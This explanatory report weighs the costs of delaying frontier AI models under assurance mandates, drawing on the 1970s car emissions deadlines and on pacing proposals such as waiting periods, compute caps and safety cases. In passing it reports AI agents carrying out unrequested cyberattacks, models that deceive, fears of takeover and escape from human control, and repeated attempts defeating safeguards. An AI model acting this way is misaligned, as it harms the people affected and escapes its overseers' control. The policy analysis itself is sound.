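# The Cost of Delay from AI Assurance Mandates

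## What does it mean for the cost of delay to be bounded?

An AI assurance mandate is a legal duty to show that an AI model meets a safety standard before anyone may train, use or release it. Showing this takes time, and it is doubtful that anyone can yet do so for the most capable models. A mandate will therefore delay some models, along with any good they do. The cost of delay is what people lose by getting those benefits late, not counting any gain in safety. The cost of delay was bounded when American car makers missed their emissions deadlines in the 1970s. Critics of mandates often treat it as unbounded, but whether it is bounded for AI depends partly on what "bounded" means.

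### Frontier models and the duty to show safety

Such proposals target frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Few companies build them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) attributes this to the computing power, energy, capital and expertise required, and adds that firms of this size can absorb the cost of compliance.

The usual way to show safety is with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal safety case to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. Engineers in such industries start the case when they start the design and keep revising it until they retire the system. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI researchers mostly write theirs at the end, when they argue that a finished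 model is safe to deploy because tests found nothing bad. Starting the case after training also delays deployment by the full time the case takes, whereas developing it alongside the model may add little delay.

Existing law mostly requires less than this. California's SB 53, as Brookings describes it, requires the largest developers to produce safety frameworks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. A developer can do all of that without proving that a model is safe, whereas an assurance mandate puts the burden of proof on the developer. *Taking control* (2023) proposed a ban on AI development above a threshold of computing power unless the developer offers affirmative evidence of safety. *Affirmative safety* (2024) set out the principle behind such a ban, that a lack of clear evidence of danger is not enough. By June 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic,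 was arguing for compulsory technical testing of frontier models, similar to the testing of aircraft.

Nobody can yet give a fully convincing safety case for the most capable models. In 2024, the British government's AI Security Institute wrote in *Safety cases at AISI* that full cases for much more advanced models were "not yet possible". Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, says that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make one for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Part of the difficulty is measuring the risk. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, which rules out a strong argument that the risk is low but doesn't establish that it is high. It also reported that slower laboratory studies finish only after more powerful models have appeared.

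How long an assurance mandate delays a model depends on how much proof the regulator wants. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes graded claims, such as that catastrophic harm of one kind is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The independent evaluator METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. A regulator who accepts arguments of this strength need not delay a model for long, while one who wants the confidence expected in nuclear engineering might delay it until the science changes.

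### What a delay withholds

A mandate can stop a model before training, before use inside the company, or before public release, and people lose different things in each case.

Delaying training withholds the new model from everyone, including the safety researchers who would have studied it, but existing models keep working. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic disclosed a voluntary delay of this sort in November 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, puts it at six weeks or more in the first stage of training the company's next model. A cap on research computing works in a similar way. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give the example of a company that uses 66% of its computing power to make models more capable. Under their scheme, that share falls to 20%, and 51%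 goes to serving customers. Those customers keep the models they have but lose the improvement that the missing research would have brought.

A delay to internal use is less visible from outside. Developers increasingly use their strongest models for AI research, with little outside oversight (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*). *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) counts this internal deployment as a key source of both the benefits and the risks of frontier AI. Holding a model back from this work slows the arrival of later models, but the public may notice nothing for months. Anthropic has adopted a small version of this delay. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, though it may still release the model or use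 it for safety research. The wait recurs with each such model. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the wait is absurdly short. He supposes that six more generations of models might follow once AI systems begin improving themselves, in which case the waits would total 84 days.

Delaying the public release of a finished model keeps it from hospitals, firms and laboratories, but the developer can still use it in-house. The next model therefore need not slip, and a customer who waits six months for one model may get its successor on the original date. Much of the loss then stops when the wait ends. Delaying training by six months is harder to recover from, because it can push back every later model by six months too. Anyone estimating "the cost of a six-month delay" should therefore specify whether release or training is delayed.

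### Putting the cost into a formula

A simple formula covers all of these cases:

**Cost of delay = (benefit lost per month × months) + (probability that the delay causes an irreversible loss × size of that loss)**

The benefit lost per month is what people would have gained from the new model beyond what they already have without it, including the benefits of older models. The second term covers a single irreversible event, such as a hostile state building a decisive system first.

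In a hypothetical example, a mandate delays a model by six months, and the world forgoes $10 billion of benefit each month. The delay also carries a 1% chance of an irreversible loss worth $5 trillion. The forgone benefit is $60 billion and the expected irreversible loss is $50 billion, so the expected cost of the delay is $110 billion. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | First term | Second term | Cost of delay |
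|---|---|---|---|
| None | $60 billion | $50 billion | $110 billion |
| Benefit lost per month is three times as large | $180 billion | $50 billion | $230 billion |
| Delay lasts five years | $600 billion | $50 billion | $650 billion |
| Irreversible loss is 100 times as large | $60 billion | $5 trillion | $5.06 trillion |
| Delay never ends | no limit | $50 billion | no limit |

(The five-year row is too kind to delay, since a longer wait gives a rival more time and the 1% would probably rise.)

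A large monthly benefit does not by itself make the cost of delay unlimited. Someone who claims that the cost has no limit must believe either that the delay will never end or that it risks a vast and irreversible loss. These beliefs need different evidence. Whether a delay ends depends on how legislators write the rule, how regulators apply it and how fast safety science advances. The chance of an irreversible loss depends mostly on what rivals can do and how quickly.

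The formula is useful only to people willing to put finite sizes on both the irreversible loss from delay and the catastrophe that a careless release might cause. If the loss is infinite, any nonzero probability of it, even one in a trillion, makes the cost of delay infinite. But a defender of mandates can call the catastrophe infinite too, and then the formula can't show which is worse.

### When the cost is bounded

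The cost of a delay is bounded if the delay ends, the loss per month stays below some limit until then, and people can make up the loss afterwards.

A waiting period, meaning a fixed time that must pass before a new model may be put to a given use, meets the first condition. A duty to present a convincing safety case does not, because it ends only when somebody can present one. A proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also fails the condition because it sets no end date. As *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes it, companies would adopt common limits on their models and hold at each one until the companies had become good enough, by an agreed measure, at understanding and monitoring what AI systems do. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) expects that getting the risk very small would take many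 years of slowdown, so a delay with that goal would end, but not soon.

Distance matters because of the second condition. The models that people would have had without the delay keep improving while the ones they do have stay the same, so the monthly loss may well grow. If it starts at $10 billion and grows by 10% a month, the first term is $77 billion over six months. A constant loss would have given $60 billion, so the growth hardly matters. Over five years, the first term is about $30 trillion instead of $600 billion, and growth accounts for nearly all of it.

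The third condition is the hardest to meet. If a factory gets a better tool six months late, it loses some output, but later growth can compensate its owners. Nothing can compensate a patient who dies in the fourth month because a drug didn't arrive until the seventh. The formula can count such deaths by multiplying the number per month by the months of delay, and the total is finite, but the cost is still not bounded in the full sense because the loss can't be reversed.

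### Gross cost and net cost

Every figure so far is a gross cost. The net cost subtracts the harm that the delay is expected to prevent. Suppose that releasing the model immediately carries some chance of a disaster that would do $20 trillion in harm, and that six months of testing lowers that chance by one percentage point. The testing then prevents $200 billion in expected harm, and since the delay has a gross cost of $110 billion, the net benefit is $90 billion. If the testing lowers the chance by only a quarter of a point, it prevents $50 billion in expected harm, and the delay has a net cost of $60 billion. The benefit equals the gross cost at a reduction of about 0.55 points. Nobody can measure the risk from a frontier model that precisely, which is one reason people who agree about the gross cost can still disagree about the policy.

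In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives perhaps the starkest account of the gross cost of delay. He observes that 170,000 people die every day and argues that AI far beyond human ability might prevent most such deaths. That figure covers every cause of death, so it would equal the deaths caused by a day's delay only if the delayed system could have prevented them all. Bostrom's own argument is about net cost, though. His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. In it, people have 40 years left to live without such a system and about 1,400 with it, so launching it raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. Once he lets safety improve over time, it is better to wait when the starting risk is high, but usually for less than ten years.

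A delay's net cost can also be higher than its gross cost, if the delay raises the overall risk. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, wants societies to have the option of holding AI back, and accepts that using it would delay benefits to people now alive. He also lists ways restraint could leave the world less safe, such as by concentrating power or provoking a backlash against safety measures.

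Three losses recur in arguments over mandates. Free-market advocates such as the Cato Institute point to forgone economic and medical benefits, as does Bostrom for different reasons. Cato includes products that never appear because regulation stifled them. Developers point to displacement, in which development, customers or staff move to developers that the mandate does not bind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that if one company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Industry leaders and national-security commentators point to the loss of a lead over rival countries. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

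Forgone benefits belong in the first term of the formula, and a forfeited lead belongs mostly in the second. Displacement is harder to place because it works mainly by reducing the safety that the delay was supposed to provide. Displacement also reduces the benefits forgone during the delay, because customers who move to an unregulated developer still get a capable model. A critic can therefore argue either point but cannot count both in full.

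## What did missed deadlines cost under the car emissions rules?

In the 1970s American car makers missed a legal deadline for cleaner exhaust, and the government kept postponing it. People breathed dirtier air than Congress had intended, but they could still buy cars. The standard eventually took hold and the industry survived, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to impose a demanding standard on AI. But the precedent is weaker than it looks, because an AI mandate would delay the product rather than the standard.

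### The 1975 deadline

Until 1970 federal regulators set emission limits that car makers could meet with existing technology, which gave the makers little reason to improve it. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest for conspiring to hold back pollution controls. Congress then tried a technology-forcing rule, meaning a standard that existing technology cannot meet (Gerard and Lave 2007, *Experiments in technology forcing*). The Clean Air Act amendments of December 1970 required 1975 models to emit at least 90% less hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide than the law allowed 1970 models. A strict limit on nitrogen oxides was to follow a year later.

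Congress also let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspend the standards for one year if it found that a suspension was essential to the public interest, that the carmakers had tried in good faith to meet them, and that the technology was not available. The EPA also had to consider a feasibility study by the National Academy of Sciences.

Five companies applied for a suspension in the spring of 1972. One of the 500 test cars in the evidence met the limits, and none had stayed within them for the 50,000 miles that the law required. But William Ruckelshaus, the head of EPA, refused the applications because his staff predicted that the makers could comply in time. The staff estimated a car's emissions at 50,000 miles by multiplying its emissions at 4,000 miles by a "deterioration factor".

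For Ford's cars, EPA set that factor at about 0.8, which implies that exhaust gets cleaner as a car ages, while the National Academy had used 2.5. A car that emitted 0.3 grams of hydrocarbon per mile at 4,000 miles would emit 0.24 grams at 50,000 miles under EPA's factor, which is within the limit of 0.41. Under the Academy's factor it would emit 0.75 grams and fail. General Motors had barely tested the most promising kind of catalytic converter, so EPA calculated emissions for a General Motors car that did not exist.

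### The court compares two mistakes

Four of the companies went to court. Judge Leventhal (1973), in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, found EPA's prediction too unreliable to outweigh the test results. He reached that view partly by asking which mistake would be worse, wrongly refusing a suspension or wrongly granting one.

George Allen, an EPA official, had already given the agency's answer at a hearing. He concluded that wrongly refusing to suspend the standard was probably the only mistake EPA could correct, because it could relax the standard later if the technology failed to arrive. If EPA suspended the standard and the technology did arrive, companies would have relied on the suspension and the year would be lost.

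Leventhal disagreed, although he did not expect EPA to force the factories to close. EPA could in theory have stopped the sale of every car that failed, but about one American job in seven depended on car production, and he wrote that this power "would undoubtedly never be exercised". He expected EPA to give way at the last moment instead, which would hurt whichever company had done most to comply. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors. If General Motors could not meet the standard in 1974, the government would probably relax it to a level the company could reach. By then Ford would have equipped its factories to build cleaner cars that cost more and drove worse than its rival's, and Leventhal saw no remedy for that.

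Wrongly granting a suspension looked less harmful. The National Academy had estimated that the effect of a one-year suspension on total emissions "appears to be small", because 1974 models already had to emit 80% less hydrocarbon and 69% less carbon monoxide than cars without controls. Leventhal added that a refusal might make the air worse if drivers disliked the 1975 models enough to keep their old cars. Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues have since shown formally, in *Regulating Untaxable Externalities*, that tighter standards for new cars keep old ones on the road longer, though they also find that tightening the standards still does more good than harm.

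The court sent the case back to EPA without ordering a suspension. Leventhal warned against reading the ruling as support for further delays after the first year.

### How one year became six

In April 1973 Ruckelshaus nevertheless suspended the 1975 standards and set looser interim ones. He set stricter interim limits for California, which bought about a tenth of the country's new cars, and these would force makers to fit catalytic converters to every new car there. He feared that putting converters on every model at once could disrupt the economy through parts shortages and faulty assembly, and he wanted the makers to practise on a smaller scale first (Senate Committee on Public Works, *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency*, 1973). Time magazine reported that he had "outraged both sides about equally".

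By March 1975 the carmakers had won two postponements and were asking for another. In *Clean Air Act*, Muskie (1975) put into the Congressional Record an article by Constance Holden of *Science*, who reported that they really wanted a five-year freeze. President Ford (1975) endorsed a freeze that June in *Statement by the President*, partly because catalytic converters turned some of the sulphur in petrol into sulphuric acid. In 1977 Congress moved the hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit to 1981. EPA still granted carbon monoxide waivers to roughly a third of 1981 and 1982 petrol cars, according to Chen, Abeles and colleagues (2004) in *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change*. The table uses their figures, in grams per mile.

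| Federal standard for cars | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 8.7 | 90 | 3.4 |
| 1973–74 models | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| Original target for 1975 (nitrogen oxides, 1976) | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| 1975–76 models | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| 1977–79 models | 1.5 | 15 | 2.0 |
| 1980 models | 0.41 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| 1981–93 models | 0.41 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

The rules allowed a one-year delay, but the hydrocarbon limit took effect five years late and the carbon monoxide limit six. The original limit on nitrogen oxides did not apply until the 1994 models, eighteen years after its first deadline.

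### How much extra pollution?

The interim standards secured most of the planned reduction in carbon monoxide. Over 50,000 miles, a car with no controls would emit about 4,500 kilograms, a car exactly at the interim limit would emit 750, and one at the original 1975 limit would emit 170. Each car sold during the delay could therefore emit up to 580 kilograms more than Congress had planned.

The closest thing to an estimate for the whole postponement is a review by federal agencies, which the White House released with President Ford's statement. The agencies compared keeping the interim standards through 1981 with several stricter options, and found that the choice would make "little difference" to air quality by 1985 in the places where cars were a problem. Average carbon monoxide levels would fall by about 70% from 1970 under any of the options, as new cars replaced old ones. Thirty regions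 had a hydrocarbon problem, and twenty of them would still exceed the health standard in 1985 even with the strictest limit on cars, because exhaust accounted for only a quarter of hydrocarbon emissions.

The White House published this review to justify the freeze, and its method suited that purpose. It mostly counted the regions that would be above or below a threshold in 1985, and did not add up the pollution people would breathe before then. Those earlier years could matter a lot. Jacobsen and colleagues modelled a later set of standards, which began with 2004 models, and found that introducing them one year earlier would have been worth $20 billion to $30 billion. That figure does not apply to the 1970s, when the cars and standards were different, but it is a reason to doubt that several years of delay cost almost nothing.

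The extra pollution continued after the delay ended. *Science* put the turnover of cars at about 10% a year, so many 1979 models were still on the road well into the 1980s, polluting at the looser limit. The extra pollution faded as owners scrapped these cars.

The standards worked in the long run. Jacobsen and colleagues find that new cars emit over 99% less of each of the three pollutants per mile than before regulation began, and that the standards caused between half and all of the decline. So the cost of the missed deadlines meets two of the three conditions for a bounded cost. The delay ended, and while it lasted, the extra pollution per car stayed close to the difference between two known limits. It fails the third because nobody could restore the health of people the extra pollution had harmed.

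### If the regulator had held firm

The harm from the missed deadlines was all pollution because the government did not enforce the original standard. If EPA had enforced it, and carmakers really had been unable to meet it, new cars would have polluted no more than planned. Instead, there would have been lost production, lost wages and a shortage of cars until the makers caught up. No one knows how large those losses would have been, because they did not occur.

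An AI regulator faces the same choice when a developer cannot show that a model is safe by the deadline.

| | The regulator gives way | The regulator holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| Cars in 1975 | Cars stay on sale and pollute more than the law intended | Sales of new models stop until they pass |
| A frontier AI model | People get the benefits and the risk stays in place | The risk from that model is held off and people wait for the benefits |

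The 1970s provide evidence about the middle column only. They show that a government can miss its own safety deadline by six years with tolerable harm when the hazard is exhaust fumes. Critics of AI mandates worry about the right-hand column, which this evidence doesn't cover because the cars stayed on sale.

Enforcing a deadline would in one way be less disruptive for AI than for cars. EPA would have blocked all new cars from any maker that failed to meet the standard, whereas people denied a new AI model could still use older ones.

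Relaxing a deadline for AI safeguards could be much more dangerous than relaxing one for car emissions. Car exhaust does its harm gradually and roughly in proportion to the amount, so an interim standard that cuts carbon monoxide by 83% also cuts the harm from it by about 83%. Safeguards on an AI model may not reduce harm in proportion. Suppose they block 83% of attempts to get help with a weapon, and each attempt is independent. Someone who tries ten times then has about an 84% chance of succeeding at least once. The National Academy could call the effect of a year's suspension small because it knew what the existing cars emitted and how many people drove them. Nobody has comparable figures for catastrophic risk from a frontier model.

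Allen's argument, which lost in 1973, is therefore stronger for AI. A regulator who wrongly refuses a model can approve it later, though that will not undo any irreversible loss from the delay. But the regulator cannot recall an open-weight model after wrongly allowing its release, because anyone can download its trained parameters and run them. The case is less clear for a model that runs only on the developer's own computers, because the developer can withdraw it but cannot undo the harm it has already done.

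Leventhal's reply to Allen also applies to AI. Suppose one developer devotes a year and much of its computing power to a safety case, and a rival doesn't prepare one. If the regulator then relaxes the rule because the rival cannot comply, the first developer's effort is wasted. Companies that expect this will prepare less. Chen and colleagues cite one account that Chrysler spent only 10% to 16% as much on emissions research as General Motors or Ford did. Some people suspected Chrysler of stalling. Ruckelshaus's compromise partly solves this problem, because every maker had to fit converters to its Californian cars and none could put off learning how. An AI regulator could similarly let a developer release an unproven model to a limited group of users, on strict conditions, while it finishes its safety case.

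### Forecasts and what followed

In 1972 a vice president of General Motors told Congress that requiring catalytic converters on 1975 models could conceivably stop the company's entire production. Lee Iacocca, Ford's president, said that without a suspension Ford would shut down, unemployment would rise by 800,000 and national output would fall by $17 billion. *Innovation and Regulation in the Automobile Sector* (Hwang and Peak, 2006) contrasts these warnings with the outcome in California, which went ahead with converters and where pollution fell drastically. Hwang worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. The comparison is not quite fair, because Iacocca was describing what would happen without a suspension, and EPA granted one.

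The narrower claim, that the industry could not fit converters on a large scale by 1975, turned out to be wrong. General Motors said in 1973 that this was out of the question. Holden reported that two years later the company had converters on 85% of its cars, and that the fuel they saved more than covered their cost. Across the industry, 85% of 1975 models had one. Ruckelshaus had also been too cautious. Time reported that he expected makers to need converters on just 10% of cars sold outside California. Honda had developed an engine that burned fuel more cleanly, and by 1975 it said it could already meet all the final standards, though the engine was thought suitable only for small cars.

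Forecasts of cost were also too high, though by less. Hwang and Peak calculate that industry estimates for the 1975 standard were 1.6 to 3.2 times the actual cost, and that a White House estimate was 1.2 to 1.8 times the actual cost. But their "actual cost" of $875 to $1,350 per car is for 1981 models, whereas the makers had forecast the cost of complying six years earlier, with cruder technology and less time. Some of the gap may therefore reflect savings that the delay made possible.

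In EPA's own comparison, which Chen and colleagues report, carmakers did not always overestimate costs. Their estimates ranged from 50% too low to 140% too high, while EPA's fell within 20% of actual costs in either direction. Hwang and Peak find that carmakers' forecasts for a set of Californian standards adopted in 1990 were seven to ten times too high, but the actual costs in that comparison come from the staff of the California Air Resources Board, the regulator that wrote the standards.

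The same board commissioned a broader check. Lents and Schwabe (2006), in *A Post Regulatory Evaluation of the Cost and Economic Impact Estimates*, sought predicted and actual costs for ten Californian rules, covering businesses from bakeries to dry cleaners, and found enough data to judge six. Industry's forecasts were higher than the regulators' in every case. The regulators got capital costs about right for five of the six. They clearly underestimated the cost of controlling leaks from oil and chemical plants, predicting $36 million for the whole district when two refineries alone spent $90 million to $100 million. A rule on a toxic gas used to sterilise equipment helped push most hospitals and clinics to give up their own sterilisers and send the work to contractors. A comparison of compliance costs can easily overlook that kind of disruption. The sample is also small, because many companies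 could not or would not say what they had spent.

The car industry absorbed its costs without much trouble. Chen and colleagues found that emissions rules had only a minor effect on total sales of new cars, although oil shocks and recessions in the same years make the effect hard to isolate. Researchers writing in Access Magazine estimated that regulation of all kinds, including safety rules, accounted for a fifth to a third of the rise in car prices from 1967 to 2001.

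This record justifies some discount on AI developers' estimates of compliance costs. If a company says required tests will cost $100 million per model, the range for the 1975 standard would suggest roughly $30 million to $60 million. That is only a rough guide, because car makers had a numerical limit to meet, a standard test to measure it, and suppliers who could compete to meet it cheaply. AI developers do not yet have an agreed measure of safety, so it is harder to say what their engineers should be making cheaper. It is also harder to guess how biased their estimates are, since car makers mostly fought the rule, while the head of at least one leading AI company has asked for compulsory testing.

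The record gives much less reason to discount warnings about time. The makers said they could not meet the full standards in 1975, and most did not meet them until the early 1980s. They might have done so sooner if Congress had refused to move the deadline, and Honda's engine suggests that some could have. But the White House review said in 1975 that the three-way converter, which treats all three pollutants at once, needed several more years of development, and the industry adopted it widely only between 1979 and 1981. Likewise, an AI developer who exaggerates the expense of a convincing safety case may still be right that it is years away.

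## How long would AI assurance mandates hold models back?

The length of the delay depends on the kind of mandate. A waiting period of two or three months might delay the automation of AI research by about two months, and a tight limit on research computing might delay it by about a year. A requirement to present a convincing safety case could hold a model back for a few weeks or many years. No American or European law makes developers of frontier models wait for approval, although the American government has been holding some models back.

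### What current law requires

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act let the largest developers release a model without anyone's approval, as long as they publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the American advocacy group ARI, counts three states with laws on safety frameworks. It objects that such laws don't guarantee that a framework is adequate. Anthropic supported the state laws, but its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that transparency is no longer enough.

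The European Union's AI Act goes further. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties, including by restricting a model or withdrawing it from the European market. The Act could therefore hold a model back, but only if the Commission uses these powers, because the developer does not have to prove anything to the Commission before release.

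In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that invites American developers to let the government examine powerful models for up to 30 days before sharing them with selected partners. The limit was 90 days in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The review is voluntary, and Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a law firm's summary, quotes a clause that rules out using the order to create compulsory licensing or preclearance.

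In practice the government has been stricter than the order. Later that month it asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approved access customer by customer, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. By July, officials were deciding which companies could use the latest models, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official, however, told CNBC that the government does not approve releases. ARI writes that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria".

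Outsiders cannot tell how long these holds will last, because they do not know what a developer must do to end one. The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It later refused to hand over key documents about the framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). A company may find such an informal hold harder to plan for than a longer wait under a published rule.

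### Fixed waits

The best-known proposal for a fixed wait comes from Amodei, who wrote two essays in late 2026 in favour of pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance without stopping all development. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had advanced much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like that could be able to take over the entire internet.

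Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compares using them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those failures directly. He believes an extra year or two spent on this work could greatly reduce the risk.

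Amodei's second essay, from November, sets out five principles for legislation. Companies would assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit to outside testing and let independent evaluators work inside the company. Governments would regulate the pace of frontier development, and a "speed limit" would keep AI systems from improving their successors too quickly. Under the speed limit, a company that trained a significantly more capable model could not use it to make future models more capable for the first 60 to 90 days after training. An agency could lengthen this wait substantially. The speed limit alone would not stop the company from selling the model during the wait.

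American developers might face longer waits in some states. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as wanting federal law to set a minimum standard that states could exceed in most areas.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modelled the effect of a 60-to-90-day wait. Lifland, who works there, reports that it would delay the point at which AI can fully automate AI research by a median of about 2 months, and the point at which AI can do nearly all white-collar work by a median of 3.5 to 5 months. Lifland stresses that both figures are highly uncertain and that the distributions are wide.

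They also generously assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, whereas Amodei would apply it only to models with significantly greater capabilities. A rule that followed his wording would probably cause less delay, unless the agency lengthened the wait. The AI Futures Project also wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does, which gives it some reason to find short waits inadequate.

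The delay is short because companies continue their research with slightly older models while they wait. Suppose the newest model would make a company's research three times as fast as people working alone, and the older model it is allowed to use makes research 2.5 times as fast. If that gap lasted a year, the company would do only as much research as it could have done in ten months with the newest models, so it would end the year two months behind. The gap matters more as AI does more of the research, which is probably why the later milestone is delayed more.

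In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), Gould and Bostock used the same model as Lifland to estimate the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. They estimated a delay of 37 days for a 14-day wait. Häggström's total of 84 days for six such waits relied on his stated assumption that no progress would happen during any of them. Gould and Bostock's results don't independently support Lifland's, since any flaw in the model would affect both.

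Others have proposed longer or stricter waits. Westover suggests that companies do AI research only with models at least six months old, as a stopgap. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest nine months. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a shorter wait, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. During that time, the company could use the model internally only for safety testing. The wait would start when the developer gave an auditor a digital fingerprint of the model. Developers could submit versions from partway through training, so some of the testing would happen during training and not add to the delay.

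### Limits on research computing

A limit on research computing slows the work that leads to new models but does not hold back any finished model. Under Dean and Larsen's scheme, a company would log every job on its chips, classify each by whether it helps make models more capable, and publish the totals after an independent auditor had checked them. Classification is the difficult step because much research improves both safety and capability. Dean and Larsen would count all such work towards the limit.

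They estimate that a cap of 15% of a company's computing, starting in January 2027, would cause a one-year delay in the "intelligence explosion", the rapid burst of progress they expect once AI systems improve themselves. They call the estimate rough and say they are not very confident in any detail of the proposal.

A simple formula gives a similar answer. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which progress depends on research labour, whether human or AI, and on the computing power available for experiments:

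**Rate of progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing^0.45**

Cutting the 66% share in Dean and Larsen's example to 15% leaves 23% of the original research computing. If labour stays the same, progress falls to 0.23^0.45, or about 51% of its former rate. Research that would have taken one year then takes nearly two.

This check is rough. A company that keeps buying chips would lose less than the formula implies, because 15% of a growing total is a growing amount. But AI systems that do research also run on chips, so the cap would reduce research labour too and increase the loss. Lifland and colleagues offer a stricter version, in which at least 70% of computing serves customers and at least 25% goes to safety research whose code and results the company publishes. That leaves at most 5% for everything else, and by the same formula progress would fall to about 31% of its former rate.

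The effect of a cap depends heavily on how much computing matters to progress. METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that the share is below 50%, because a company whose researchers work faster will also give them more computing, which accounts for part of the acceleration. If so, a cap would be more effective than METR's figure suggests. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) reports that in two families of open-weight models, the length of task a model could complete rose steadily with the computing used to train it. The paper's theory implies that halving the growth rate of computing would also halve the growth rate of task length. A cap like Dean and Larsen's is different because it cuts research computing once and then lets it grow with the company.

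A cap slows research immediately, while a wait has little effect until AI does much of the research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates caps as similar to waits or slightly better, and recommends using both if politically feasible.

Some of the delay may disappear when a limit ends. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) examines a proposal by OpenAI's Pachocki that companies agree not to train models that score below a set perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. Researchers could still discover better methods during the limit and save them. Once the limit ended, a company could use them all at once and might return to something close to its original path. A cap on computing has a similar weakness, because the company could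 move its chips back to capabilities research.

This catching up reduces the cost of delay, since a one-year limit would leave people less than a year behind in the end. It also reduces the safety gained, because dangerous capabilities would arrive sooner and more rapidly. Larsen and colleagues still support Pachocki's proposal. They think the extra time is worth having unless the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the delay does good, and they would prefer to limit the discovery of new methods as well.

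### Safety cases

A legislature can't set in advance how long a safety case will delay a model. Under what Westover calls safety-case-based pacing, a company must convince outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape human control. If they are unconvinced, the company halts development until it has dealt with their concerns, so the wait depends on what those concerns are and how hard they are to fix. ARI's blueprint would also stop development or deployment while the developer and the regulator disputed whether a safeguard was adequate.

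Westover's main worry about the wait is that it would be too short. Nobody knows how to make a compelling case for a dangerous model, so auditors would have to rely on judgement while under heavy pressure to let progress continue. Westover expects them to approve weak cases, so that companies carry on as before "but now with a stamp of approval". The mandate would then achieve little, though it would also cause little delay.

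Westover also worries that the halt could last too long, which would delay the benefits of AI and might let an adversary build powerful AI first. Westover treats this as a smaller problem than the opposite one. Both could happen under the same law if auditors approved weak cases for years and then, after a serious accident, refused every case.

Westover thinks that even a perfect test of whether a model was safe to deploy would leave problems. Thieves could steal a company's methods before it had built anything that auditors would block. Companies might also avoid tests in which a model could misbehave, because a bad result would stop their work. A fixed wait gives them less reason to hide bad results, since its length doesn't depend on what the tests find.

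Westover's colleagues are less opposed to the idea than this suggests. Lifland and colleagues called a legal limit on risk, enforced by outside assessors, "our best guess as to the ideal regulatory regime", provided that governments had time to prepare and did it competently. Their example was a limit of 1% existential risk per month. A company that stayed just under that limit for a year would create a risk of about 11% (1 − 0.99^12 ≈ 0.11). Many regulators would want far less risk than that, and a lower limit would probably make companies wait longer.

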